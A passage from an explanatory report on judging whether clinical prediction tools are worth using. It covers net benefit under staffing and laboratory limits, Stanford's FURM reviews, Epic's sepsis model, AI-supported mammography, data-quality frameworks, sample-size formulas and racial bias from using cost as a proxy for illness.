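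| The 300 people with the highest software scores, if they include 60 cases | 60 | 47 |

Testing the people the software flags still finds almost five times as many cases as testing people at random, but the net gain has fallen from 44 to 14. The software has also lost its advantage over the symptom questions. Its higher sensitivity doesn't help when the laboratory can't test most of the people flagged, and a slightly higher share of the people flagged by the questions have TB.

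Testing the 300 flagged people with the highest scores could restore the advantage. This assumes that 60 of them have TB, which is plausible for software this accurate. If so, testing only these 300 has a higher net gain than testing all 921 flagged people. The other 621 would include 28 people with TB, a risk of 4.5%, which is just below the district's threshold. The cut-off would therefore have been slightly too low even if the laboratory could test everyone flagged.

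The district has to check whether the ranking works this well in its own patients, because scars from healed TB can also produce high scores. Some of the highest scorers may be so ill that they would soon have come to a clinic anyway, although finding them early could still protect their families. The district also has to decide what to tell 621 people who have a suspicious X-ray and no test.

*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) uses the term "realized net benefit" for the benefit that remains under such limits. It distinguishes an absolute limit, such as three intensive-care beds, from a relative one, where a hospital can convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients. Conversion recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false positive that takes up a converted bed does more harm. In the TB district, a private laboratory that charged twice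 as much would be the equivalent of the converted beds. If the ministry still paid no more than $200 per case, t for those extra tests would be 10%, and only people above that risk should have one.

Jung, Kashyap and colleagues at Stanford had earlier studied capacity limits on a hospital ward in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (2020). They used a model that predicted which newly admitted patients would die within a year. Doctors would offer those patients advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want if they became too ill to say. A palliative-care nurse reviewed the records of 178 patients and judged 29% of the patients suitable. With about nine admissions a day, that meant two or three suitable patients daily.

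The researchers then simulated 5,000 days on the ward. They varied how many conversations the doctors could have each day, how long each one took and how many patients refused. If doctors have time for only one conversation a day, a second correct flag achieves nothing, and some patients go home before the conversation is finished. Both problems could cut the benefit significantly. Holding the conversation after discharge recovered some of the lost benefit, and was likely to help patients more than adding the same resources on the ward.

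The study also shows that the threshold can depend on how benefit is measured. Jung and colleagues measured it as savings in health spending over six months. They estimated that planning saved $8,472 for a suitable patient and cost $3,324 for an unsuitable one, which implies a t of 3,324/(3,324 + 8,472), or 28%. But a patient who dies sooner also costs less, so spending is a poor guide to whether the conversation was good for the patient. The researchers note that the method would work equally well with a measure of comfort or of unwanted care avoided, and either could give a very different threshold.

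### Stanford's FURM assessments

Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital group, has made this kind of estimate part of a routine procedure. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe its assessments of "fair, useful and reliable AI models" (FURM). A clinician, researcher or supplier brings a proposal to the data science team, which works through three stages:

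1. **What and why.** The team defines the problem and draws the workflow, including any alternatives to AI. It simulates the benefit given the model's accuracy and the staff's capacity, projects the finances, and interviews clinicians, developers and patient representatives about ethical problems.
2. **How.** The team specifies the model and how to test it on local data, checks that the hospital's computer systems can run it, and finds people to take charge of the workflow, the budget and the software.
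3. **Impact.** The team plans a silent trial, in which the model runs but nobody sees its output, and then a live one, in which staff act on it. It also plans the monitoring and decides what would lead to an update or retirement.

The first stage doesn't require a finished model, so the hospital can reject an idea before anyone builds it. A committee of senior leaders reads each report and decides what to support. By 2024 the team had taken six proposals through the first stage:

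| Proposal | Patients a year | Finances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find peripheral arterial disease (narrowed leg arteries) | 1,400 | Self-sustaining | Went forward |
| Improve records and billing codes for inpatients | 35,000 | Self-sustaining | Went forward |
| Measure calcium in heart arteries from existing CT scans | 5,800 | Self-sustaining | Had not gone forward; it was unclear who would act on the scores |
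| Prevent emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | Needs outside money | Stopped: it required full-time nurses for too few patients |
| Screen emergency patients for a severe type of heart attack | 150 | Needs outside money | Stopped: the cost was high for so few patients |
| Identify sepsis that begins in hospital | 2,700 | Needs outside money | Had not gone forward; missed cases would cost too much relative to the gains |

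Except for the sepsis proposal, the reasons for stopping had little to do with model accuracy. The cancer project could become worthwhile if it covered more types of cancer, because the same nurses would then reach more patients. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating one model into a workflow costs over $200,000. Dropping a weak proposal at the first stage can therefore save a lot of money.

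Stanford makes its projections from the hospital's point of view, which is not always the patient's. The billing project affected by far the most people and paid for itself, but the ethics reviewers warned that it could raise patients' own bills. Callahan and colleagues also describe a proposal to have the language model GPT-4 draft replies to patients' messages. The team assessed only its ethics before the pilot, so any estimate of its usefulness had to come from the pilot.

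Under this procedure, the team could complete only about one stage of one assessment a month, and it needed financial data that other hospitals might find harder to get. The 2024 paper also does not compare the predicted benefits with what happened after the two projects went live, so it is stronger evidence that a hospital can make such estimates than that the estimates are accurate.

Stanford still uses FURM. Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI* states that every new AI tool is assessed before adoption. Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, explains in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) that the hospital now separates "hard" value, such as savings or shorter stays, from "soft" value. It pays for software that writes up consultations because the software improves doctors' visits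 with patients, even though it doesn't increase the number of visits.

### The Epic sepsis model

Predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is attractive because early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. University of Michigan researchers tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review.

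Part of the gap came from how Epic labeled sepsis cases. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so some of its alarms may only have flagged cases a doctor already suspected.

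Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. With the cut-off at each site set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

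The second version of the sepsis score is clearly better, but whether it is good enough depends on the hospital. Suppose nurses are willing to assess up to five flagged patients to find one with sepsis, a threshold of 20%. By this standard, the alerts would do more harm than good at the University of Michigan, where 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, but would be worthwhile at Oregon Health & Science University, where 26% did. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital can't safely copy another's cut-off.

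The model's usefulness depends as much on how staff are expected to respond to an alert as on the site. If an alert calls a nurse at once because sepsis is likely within 12 hours, staff handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. If it only puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, they handle four to eight. The model is therefore better suited to a watchlist than to an urgent call. Wong and colleagues also found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

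A sepsis model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the model silently on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.94 under the definition American regulators use for hospital quality, 0.89 under the main research definition and 0.85 under the public-health surveillance definition, where its net benefit was also lowest. An alert could help patients most before a doctor suspects sepsis. Under the research definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the analysis used only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early sign of suspicion.

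As of August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first. In a 2026 meta-analysis that pooled tests of Epic's tools, the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the new version, but not of the hospitals still running the old one. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

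### Swedish mammography

A large trial in Sweden did find a benefit for patients' diagnoses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomised to two ways of reading mammograms. In the usual method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest.

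Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Its net benefit was therefore higher at every threshold t, so the women, their doctors and the health service could disagree completely about t and still prefer it. It also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% in interim results, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial, whereas a sepsis alert adds to the demands on staff. Recall and further tests after a suspicious mammogram were already in place.

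The benefit to health is less certain than the gain in detection. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which a good programme should reduce, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm. Finding these cancers raises measured sensitivity without helping anyone. Because the benefit also depends on the comparator, a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram would save much less reading time. A country without enough surgeons might not be able to treat the extra cancers promptly.

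### What net benefit leaves out

Net benefit treats every true positive as equally beneficial and every false positive as equally harmful. In the TB district, finding an infectious teacher counts the same as finding someone who lives alone. A sputum test is a small nuisance for most people, but it could cost a day labourer a day's pay. A single total also doesn't show whether errors are more common in some groups. The formula treats a missed case as no worse than doing nothing, although a person with TB who is told their X-ray is clear may ignore a cough for longer than if they had never been X-rayed.

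Net benefit also leaves out staff attention. It gives every false positive the same weight, but the 30th false alarm of a shift can do more damage than the first if the nurse then ignores the next alarm, which is real. Si and colleagues warn that several tools running permanently in the same record system can together cause alert fatigue, even if each looks acceptable alone. They also describe net benefit as "blind to context", because it can't show whether staff will be able or willing to act.

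The basic formula also leaves out the cost of running the tool. To correct for this, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people one would be willing to check to find one case if the tool were perfect. If the TB district would X-ray at most 500 people per case, each X-ray subtracts 1/500 of a true positive from the net gain, or ten true positives for all 5,000 people. The software's net gain falls from 44 to 34. The symptom questions cost almost nothing, so their net gain stays at 29 and the software's lead shrinks from 15 to five.

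Vickers and colleagues argue that, in principle, even a small advantage is worth taking, whether or not it is statistically significant. Someone rushing home should take the bus with the shorter average journey, even if the difference could be due to chance. This advice is sound when both options are already available. A district that would have to buy machines and train staff to gain five true positives should first find out how certain that gain is, and confidence intervals can help it decide whether a trial is worth the money.

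A full cost-effectiveness analysis would cover most of these omissions, but it takes far longer and needs many more figures. Vickers and colleagues suggest reserving it for close decisions. If a tool has no net benefit at any reasonable threshold, even before its price is counted, the team can reject it without further analysis.

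## Whether the data fit the purpose

A tool's benefit depends on its accuracy, which depends on the data available to build and test it. *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* defines data quality as the degree to which data meet the requirements of their intended use. The same dataset can therefore suit one task but not another. A hospital's billing records may be well suited to forecasting its income but useless for recognising early sepsis, because clerks often assign billing codes after the patient has gone home.

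For any given task, a dataset has to pass five tests:

| Test | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Enough cases | Are there enough people, and enough with the outcome, for the planned model? |
| Trustworthy labels | Does the recorded answer match what happened to the patient? |
| Coverage | Do the records include the kinds of people and places that the tool will serve? |
| Availability | Would staff have each piece of information when they make the decision? |
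| Access | May the team lawfully use the data, and can it get them in a usable form? |

The data have to pass every test. A model trained on a million records with wrong labels will still learn the wrong answers. A team that builds a model has to apply the tests to its training data, while a team that buys one, or uses a language model that needs no local training, can apply them to a smaller set of local test cases.

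### Enough cases

A model trained on too few people tends to overfit, which makes its predictions too extreme. It might give a 60% risk to new patients whose true risk is 45%, and a 5% risk to those whose true risk is 9%. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, set out how many people a regression needs to keep this overfitting small:

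n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

- n is the number of people in the training data.
- p is the number of weights that the team considers for the model, including any it later drops. It usually exceeds the number of variables, because a tumour grade with three categories takes two weights.
- S is the shrinkage factor, the number by which the team would have to multiply the weights to make the predictions right, on average, in new patients. A value of 1 means no overfitting, and the usual target of 0.9 allows 10%.
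- R² (the Cox–Snell version) measures how much of the variation in the outcome the team expects the model to explain in new patients. For a yes-or-no outcome it can't reach 1. Its maximum is 0.75 if half of the people have the outcome, 0.48 if 10% do and 0.11 if 1% do.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model using multinomial logistic regression* explains that the formula comes from an older estimate of the shrinkage factor, S = 1 − p/LR. LR measures how much better the model fits its training data than a model with no predictors would. It grows with the number of people, n: LR = −n ln(1 − R²/S). R² is divided by S because a model looks better on its training data than on new patients. Substituting this expression into the estimate of S and solving for n gives the formula.

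Take 20 weights, a target S of 0.9 and an expected R² of 0.1. Then R²/S is 0.111, ln(1 − 0.111) is −0.1178, and

n = 20 / (−0.1 × −0.1178) ≈ 1,698 people.

If 30% of them have the outcome, that is about 509 events, or 25 for each weight. A popular rule of thumb requires only ten events per weight, which would take 667 people. The rule can also overestimate how many people are needed. Riley and colleagues give the example of predicting pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that affects about 5% of pregnant women. With 30 weights and an R² of 0.05, the formula requires 5,249 women, which is fewer than nine events per weight.

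Limiting overfitting is one of four criteria for a yes-or-no outcome, and the study needs the largest of the four answers. For the example with 20 weights and a 30% risk, they are roughly:

| Aim | People needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points | 320 |
| Keep the average error in individual risks to 5 percentage points | 880 |
| Keep overfitting to 10% | 1,700 |
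| Keep the model's apparent fit within 0.05 of its true fit, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 530 |

These criteria mostly concern average performance, but a hospital has only one dataset, which may happen to produce a worse model than average. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a clinical prediction model*, therefore suggest a simulation. The team first specifies a plausible true model. It then draws a simulated training set of the planned size, trains its own model on that set and tests it on 100,000 simulated patients, repeating these steps at least 1,000 times.

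They tried the method on predicting complications among women who already had pre-eclampsia, where the formula requires 456 women. They measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. With 456 women, a regression that shrinks its weights had an average slope of 1.03, but 95% of the simulated slopes ran from 0.73 to 1.45. With 75 women, the average was still 0.93, but the range was −0.03 to 3.23. Even with 456 women, some women's estimated risk could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on who was in the training set. A hospital advising individual patients may need far more people than the formula suggests.

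Complex models usually need far more data than regression because they try out many combinations of variables and cut-off points, so they estimate far more than one weight per variable. Riley and colleagues' 2020 guidance warns that machine learning might remain unstable even with more than 200 events per predictor. The formula doesn't cover such models, but the simulation does. A team could also use the simulation to check whether TabPFN, which has already been trained on artificial tables, needs fewer local patients.

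Many researchers neglect sample-size calculations. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites a review in which 67% of studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small. Buyers also need a separate sample-size calculation for testing a finished model. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many such tests are too small to give reliable answers.

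### Labels, and blanks that carry meaning

Adding more patients to a dataset does not correct a label that is consistently wrong. Feldman, Faust and colleagues (2017) point out in *Beyond Volume* that a missing diagnosis in a health record doesn't mean the patient is healthy. Doctors often don't record obesity, for instance, so a model trained on obesity codes would partly learn whose doctor enters the code. A team could avoid this by calculating the label from height and weight. An apparent rise in a disease may also only reflect new coding, since the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases added about 55,000 diagnostic codes.

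Labels that depend on human judgement need a different check. In *We Need to Talk About Data*, Olsson and Sahlgren (2021) draw on their work on language software for companies and public bodies. They describe one team that assumed its labels were good, then found that the people who had assigned them often disagreed, and had to start the labelling again. A hospital could check for such disagreement in an afternoon by asking two clinicians to label the same 100 records separately.

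Blanks can also be informative, as they were in the Nigerian HIV records. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a record with no cholesterol result. The doctor may have seen no reason to order the test, which suggests that the patient's risk of heart disease is low. Filling the blank with the average cholesterol level would hide this. A model that uses the blank will lose that information if the clinic starts testing everyone.

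The right way to handle a missing value depends on why it is missing. If a laboratory drops tubes at random, leaving those patients out reduces the sample but introduces no bias. Feldman and colleagues consider such random loss unrealistic in most health data. If older patients miss more tests, statisticians can often use age to estimate the missing values. If people skip a test because they feel too ill to travel, and nothing else in the record shows how ill they are, the data alone can't reveal the bias, so someone has to ask the staff or the patients.

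### Coverage of people and places

North-East Nigeria has about 30 million people and eight working CT scanners. Muhammed, Matiza and Delahunt explain in *Designing AI Algorithms to Suit Local Context* that patients cross from Chad and Cameroon to use the scanners in Borno state. When machines break down in nearby Gombe or Bauchi, patients from there go to Maiduguri, Borno's capital, and patients can also travel the other way. One hospital's scans may therefore reflect which machines were working that month more than who lives in the area.

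An assessor could spot this by counting the scans by month and by the patient's home district. The total number of scans would not reveal it, even if it were large. The coverage needed also depends on the exact task. In an example from Muhammed and colleagues, a malaria program that identifies the species needs examples of every species found locally, and one that checks patients after treatment needs images of drug-damaged parasites. Gaps in coverage can also make a tool unfair to the people missing from its data.

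### Leakage from after the decision

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, when patients arrive, whose kidneys will fail during their stay. Its database has one row per stay, with a column for whether the patient saw a kidney specialist. Doctors call the specialist once the kidneys begin to fail, so a model that used this column would appear very accurate on old records. But the column is always empty when a patient arrives, so it can't help with the prediction the hospital wants.

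Leakage occurs when the training data include information from after the decision the model is meant to support. Testing on held-out patients doesn't reveal the problem, because their records contain the same kind of later information. The team has to rebuild each record as it stood when the decision was made.

The date on an entry may not be enough to show whether a model could have used it. If a nurse takes blood at nine in the morning but the result reaches the record only in the afternoon, a noon prediction can't use it. Vollmer and colleagues warn that combining data from several systems adds further delay. They advise training on earlier patients and testing on later ones, in a way that reflects how the data arrive. This would show whether performance holds up over time, but the kidney model would still pass unless the team also removed the specialist column.

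### Access and data-readiness levels

Even excellent data can be inaccessible. Olsson and Sahlgren describe a team that planned to use text they believed was in the public domain, then found it was a licensed commercial news feed. In another project, managers agreed to release the data, but staff withheld them, unsure what the project would lead to. Other teams received their data as PDF files, which software can't reliably convert into usable text.

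To find such problems early, they use data-readiness levels, a scheme that Neil Lawrence proposed in 2017. It has three bands:

- Band C is access: whether the data exist, whether the team may use them and whether its software can read them.
- Band B is validity: whether the team knows what the data contain and has dealt with duplicates, errors and missing values.
- Band A is utility: whether the data are sufficient for the particular task.

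The lowest level in band C is "hearsay data", and the scheme's example is the claim "We have lots of data!" Olsson and Sahlgren add 15 questions, which a team answers with yes, partially, no or don't know. They treat "don't know" as the worst answer, which is sensible because a team that knows it has no licence can apply for one. A team has to reassess band A whenever the project's goal changes. One team had clean, accessible text but no labels, because nobody had planned for the labelling work.

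### The METRIC framework

The METRIC framework looks more closely at what a dataset contains. Schwabe and colleagues drew it from 120 publications on data quality, which between them used 461 different terms. They reduced these to 15 dimensions in five clusters:

| Cluster | What the team examines | A fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Errors by devices and people, missing values, reliability of the source | Two radiologists outline the same tumour differently |
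| Timeliness | Whether the data and the labels are recent enough | Cholesterol readings from 20 years ago in a model of today's heart risk |
| Representativeness | Variety of people and sources, amount of data, balance between outcomes | No patients under 30 in data for a tool meant for all ages |
| Informativeness | Clarity, duplicates, meaningful blanks, usefulness of each variable | The same record appears twice |
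| Consistency | Formats, contradictions, differences between sites or periods | A patient without kidneys has a diagnosis of kidney stones |

A team would use it as follows:

1. Check that the dataset has documentation, security and privacy protection. The framework treats these as prerequisites.
2. State what the model is for, since most judgements depend on it.
3. For each dimension, choose a measure, obtain a result and decide whether that result is good enough for this use.

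Teams short of time should start with six dimensions: the three under representativeness, human error, the usefulness of each variable, and differences between sites or periods.

The third step is harder than it looks, because the framework doesn't yet provide measures or thresholds for passing. A team whose radiologists disagree on one scan in ten has to decide for itself whether that is tolerable. Cleaner data are also not always better, because a model trained only on sharp images may fail in a clinic with an old, noisy machine.

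None of METRIC's 15 dimensions covers whether staff would have a piece of information when they make a decision. The column about the kidney specialist could be accurate, complete and highly useful for prediction, so it could get full marks under METRIC.

### PROBAST+AI

PROBAST+AI would catch that column, because it asks whether each predictor would be available when people intend to use the model. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, updated a 2019 tool for judging studies of prediction models, after three rounds of surveys and a consensus meeting. It works for regression and machine learning alike, in four steps:

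1. Specify the purpose: which patients, which model, what it is compared with, which outcome, when and where.
2. Decide whether the study builds a model, tests one or does both.
3. Answer questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. There are 16 for building a model and 18 for testing one. Then rate each of the four areas as a low, high or unclear concern. For the first three, also rate whether the study matches the intended use.
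4. Combine the ratings into overall judgements.

The tool has separate ratings for the quality of a model and the trustworthiness of its test results. A buyer needs both, because a careful test can show that a badly built model performs poorly, and a good model can look better or worse than it is if the test is careless. The rating for intended use matters just as much, since a buyer may learn little about people who visit a village clinic from a sound study of hospital patients.

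Answering the questions would reveal faults such as samples that are too small, labels assigned by someone who had seen the predictors, poor handling of missing data and tests that ignore calibration. It would also reveal a side effect of a common way to train models for rare diseases. Developers may use equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which can help the model learn, according to METRIC. But the model's predictions then reflect a disease rate of 50%, so it will overestimate risk in a population where 2% of people are sick. PROBAST+AI therefore includes a question about whether the developers recalibrated the model afterwards.

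Moons and colleagues use "data leakage" in a different sense from the kidney example. They mean that training data have reached the test set, as when one X-ray of a patient is used for training and another for testing. The model can then score well by recognising the patient.

PROBAST+AI depends on what researchers report. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version, partly because many of the studies it reviewed predated PROBAST+AI and left out details the new version requires. It expected a full assessment to be "dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias". A hospital is in a stronger position than a reviewer because it can ask a supplier for the missing details before it pays.

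### The COVID-19 imaging models of 2020

Many teams skipped these checks early in the pandemic, with poor results. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Michael Roberts and colleagues, 2021) reviewed models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose the disease or predict its course. The search found 2,212 studies from 1 January to 3 October 2020. An initial screening left 415, and 62 of those passed a check on how well they reported their methods. The reviewers judged that none of the models in those 62 was of potential clinical use.

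Many of the faults were in the data. Some teams took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a public collection of children aged one to five with pneumonia. A model could score well on these by distinguishing adults from children. Other teams used public collections that anyone could contribute to, so they could not confirm that the patients had COVID-19. Some collections merged older ones under a new name. The reviewers called these "Frankenstein datasets", and a team that trained on one collection and tested on another could unknowingly use the same images for both. Many teams also tested their models only on images from the same sources as the training images.

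Of the five tests, the comparison images of children failed the one for coverage, and the unconfirmed diagnoses failed the one for labels. Data access, usually an obstacle, had become misleadingly easy. Asking METRIC's questions about demographics, duplicates and the origin of data would have exposed most of these problems before training began. Applying PROBAST+AI would have revealed the overlap between training and test images. Neither check requires advanced statistics, and a radiologist would have noticed the small children after opening a few dozen of the comparison images.

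The review's verdict applies to models that teams built within months from whatever images they could find, not to all software for reading chest images. The TB programs demonstrate that software can read such images. The rush also extended beyond imaging. Moons and colleagues mention 381 models for predicting the course of COVID-19, all published within the first 15 months of the pandemic.

### Too poor for any method, or only for a complex one

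Switching to a simpler method helps with some problems in a dataset but not others. Wrong labels, missing groups of patients and information recorded after the decision would mislead a regression or a points score just as they would a neural network. If half of the HIV clinic's "missed" patients had collected their drugs elsewhere, even a receptionist's tally of missed visits would be wrong.

A shortage of cases is different, because a simpler model needs fewer. Suppose a hospital has sound records of 400 patients, 10% of whom had the outcome, and expects an R² of 0.07. The formula requires about 124 patients per weight, so the records would support a regression with three weights, such as age, blood pressure and one laboratory result. A model with 20 weights would need about 2,500 patients. The hospital should use earlier research to choose the three variables, because testing 20 on its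 own records and keeping the best three would still count as 20 weights.

The hospital could also use a model developed elsewhere and adjust only the overall level of risk. This would take about 139 people if 10% have the outcome, by the criterion for estimating overall risk. The model's weights may not suit local patients, but 400 records would allow an initial check of how well the model performs.

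Collecting data is the right first project when the case for a tool is otherwise strong. Staff should have an effective way to act on the tool's output, and the team should be able to name the missing information and get it before clinical practice changes. A hospital with 40 eligible patients a month would need about five years to reach 2,500 patients, and treatment might change by then. It would do better to pool records with other hospitals or settle for the smaller model. The best data projects are useful even if nobody builds or buys the software.

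The TB screening programme in Delhi's slums is a good candidate for testing a random sample of people with unflagged X-rays, because it gave none of its 150,191 such people a sputum test. It could test 3,000 people from a similar group. If none of them had TB, the programme could be about 95% confident that fewer than 150 people in a group of that size did, which would put the software's sensitivity at roughly 85% or more. If a dozen had TB, the programme was probably sending hundreds of people with TB home untreated, and it could lower the software's cut-off score or test people with a cough whatever their X-ray showed.

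## Bias: when to repair, restrict or refuse

A dataset can pass all five tests for patients as a whole and still fail them for one group. Bias here means systematic error that falls unequally on groups. A blood-pressure cuff that reads 5 mmHg too high for everyone is inaccurate but not biased in this sense. A model that predicts a higher risk of stroke for 80-year-olds than for 30-year-olds isn't biased either, because their risk really is higher.

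*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition of bias that includes discrimination in the society the data come from. Such discrimination also counts as bias under the narrower definition whenever it makes a tool wrong about something its users need to know.

### Where bias comes from

An assessor needs to know where an error arises before choosing a remedy, because collecting more data cures only one of the four common kinds:

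| Source | Example | Would more records of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the data | A program for detecting kidney injury did worse for women because of a sex imbalance in its training data | Yes, if they come from the missing group |
| How things are measured | Pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin | No, new readings would have the same error |
| What the label stands for | A program uses the cost of care to stand for illness | No, new cost records would have the same gap |
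| How people use the output | A clinic refuses a three-month drug supply to patients likely to miss visits, instead of phoning them | No, the prediction may already be right |

Even the first kind is hard to predict from the make-up of the data. The model in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* had an AUC of 0.90 for White patients and 0.87 for Black patients, and its developers suspect the difference arose because there were fewer Black patients. But *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* cites a program for detecting weak heart function that was trained only on non-Hispanic White patients and worked consistently across other racial groups. A gap in the training data is therefore a reason to test whether a tool works for the missing group.

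Measurement error can also occur in written notes. The same review cites a study in which Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one negative description in their notes. A program trained on those notes may learn the writers' attitudes along with the medical facts.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

The best-known case of a misleading label comes from American care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

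The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

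At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings showed that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The error was treating cost as a measure of illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations for the lower spending,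 such as transport, work, childcare, distrust and discrimination by doctors.

To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no software can know in advance. A better guide to what a developer could achieve is the team's experiment with labels. They trained three models in the same way on the same patients, leaving out race each time, and looked at the 3% with the highest scores:

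| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the future spending. These programmes work mainly by preventing crises in people with chronic disease, so a measure of illness fits their purpose better, though a hospital that only wanted to find expensive patients might still choose the cost model.

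The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

More data would not have fixed the bias. The manufacturer's dataset had about 75 times as many patients as the hospital's and showed the same bias. Extra patients would have made the cost predictions more accurate, but accurate cost predictions ranked sick Black patients too low. Adding only Black patients would not have helped either, since the software already predicted their costs well.

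### A perfect record of unequal care

Alderman and colleagues point out that even error-free records would contain society's inequalities. Suppose a country had such records. In each of two groups, 1,000 people see a doctor about chest pain and 100 of them have narrowed heart arteries. Doctors order scans more readily for the first group, so they find 60 of the cases there and only 30 in the second. The records list every visit, scan and diagnosis accurately. What should a model trained on them predict?

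If the label is a diagnosis, the model will predict a risk of 6% for the first group and 3% for the second. Those figures are right for a manager ordering next year's drugs who expects doctors to behave as before, but wrong for a doctor deciding whom to scan, because the actual risk is 10% in both groups. A doctor who followed the model would scan even fewer people in the second group, and the low number of diagnoses recorded there the next year would appear to confirm the model's prediction.

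Using deaths as the label wouldn't solve the problem. People in the second group would die more often because doctors had missed their disease, and the model would correctly predict their higher risk. A cardiologist could use that prediction to treat them sooner, but a surgeon could use it to refuse to operate on them.

The model should therefore predict what the decision depends on, which here is the chance that a scan would find disease. Diagnoses alone can't reveal that chance, because people with undiagnosed disease look the same in the record as healthy people. Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that different causal stories can produce the same dataset, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge. In this country, researchers could estimate the chance for each group by scanning a random sample of its members.

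### Why leaving out race or sex does not work

The care-management software never used race, so removing race could not have repaired it. Other data in a patient's record often carry the same information. Insurance status or address can be a proxy for race, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes programs that infer a patient's self-reported race from medical images, even after researchers obscure the obvious clues.

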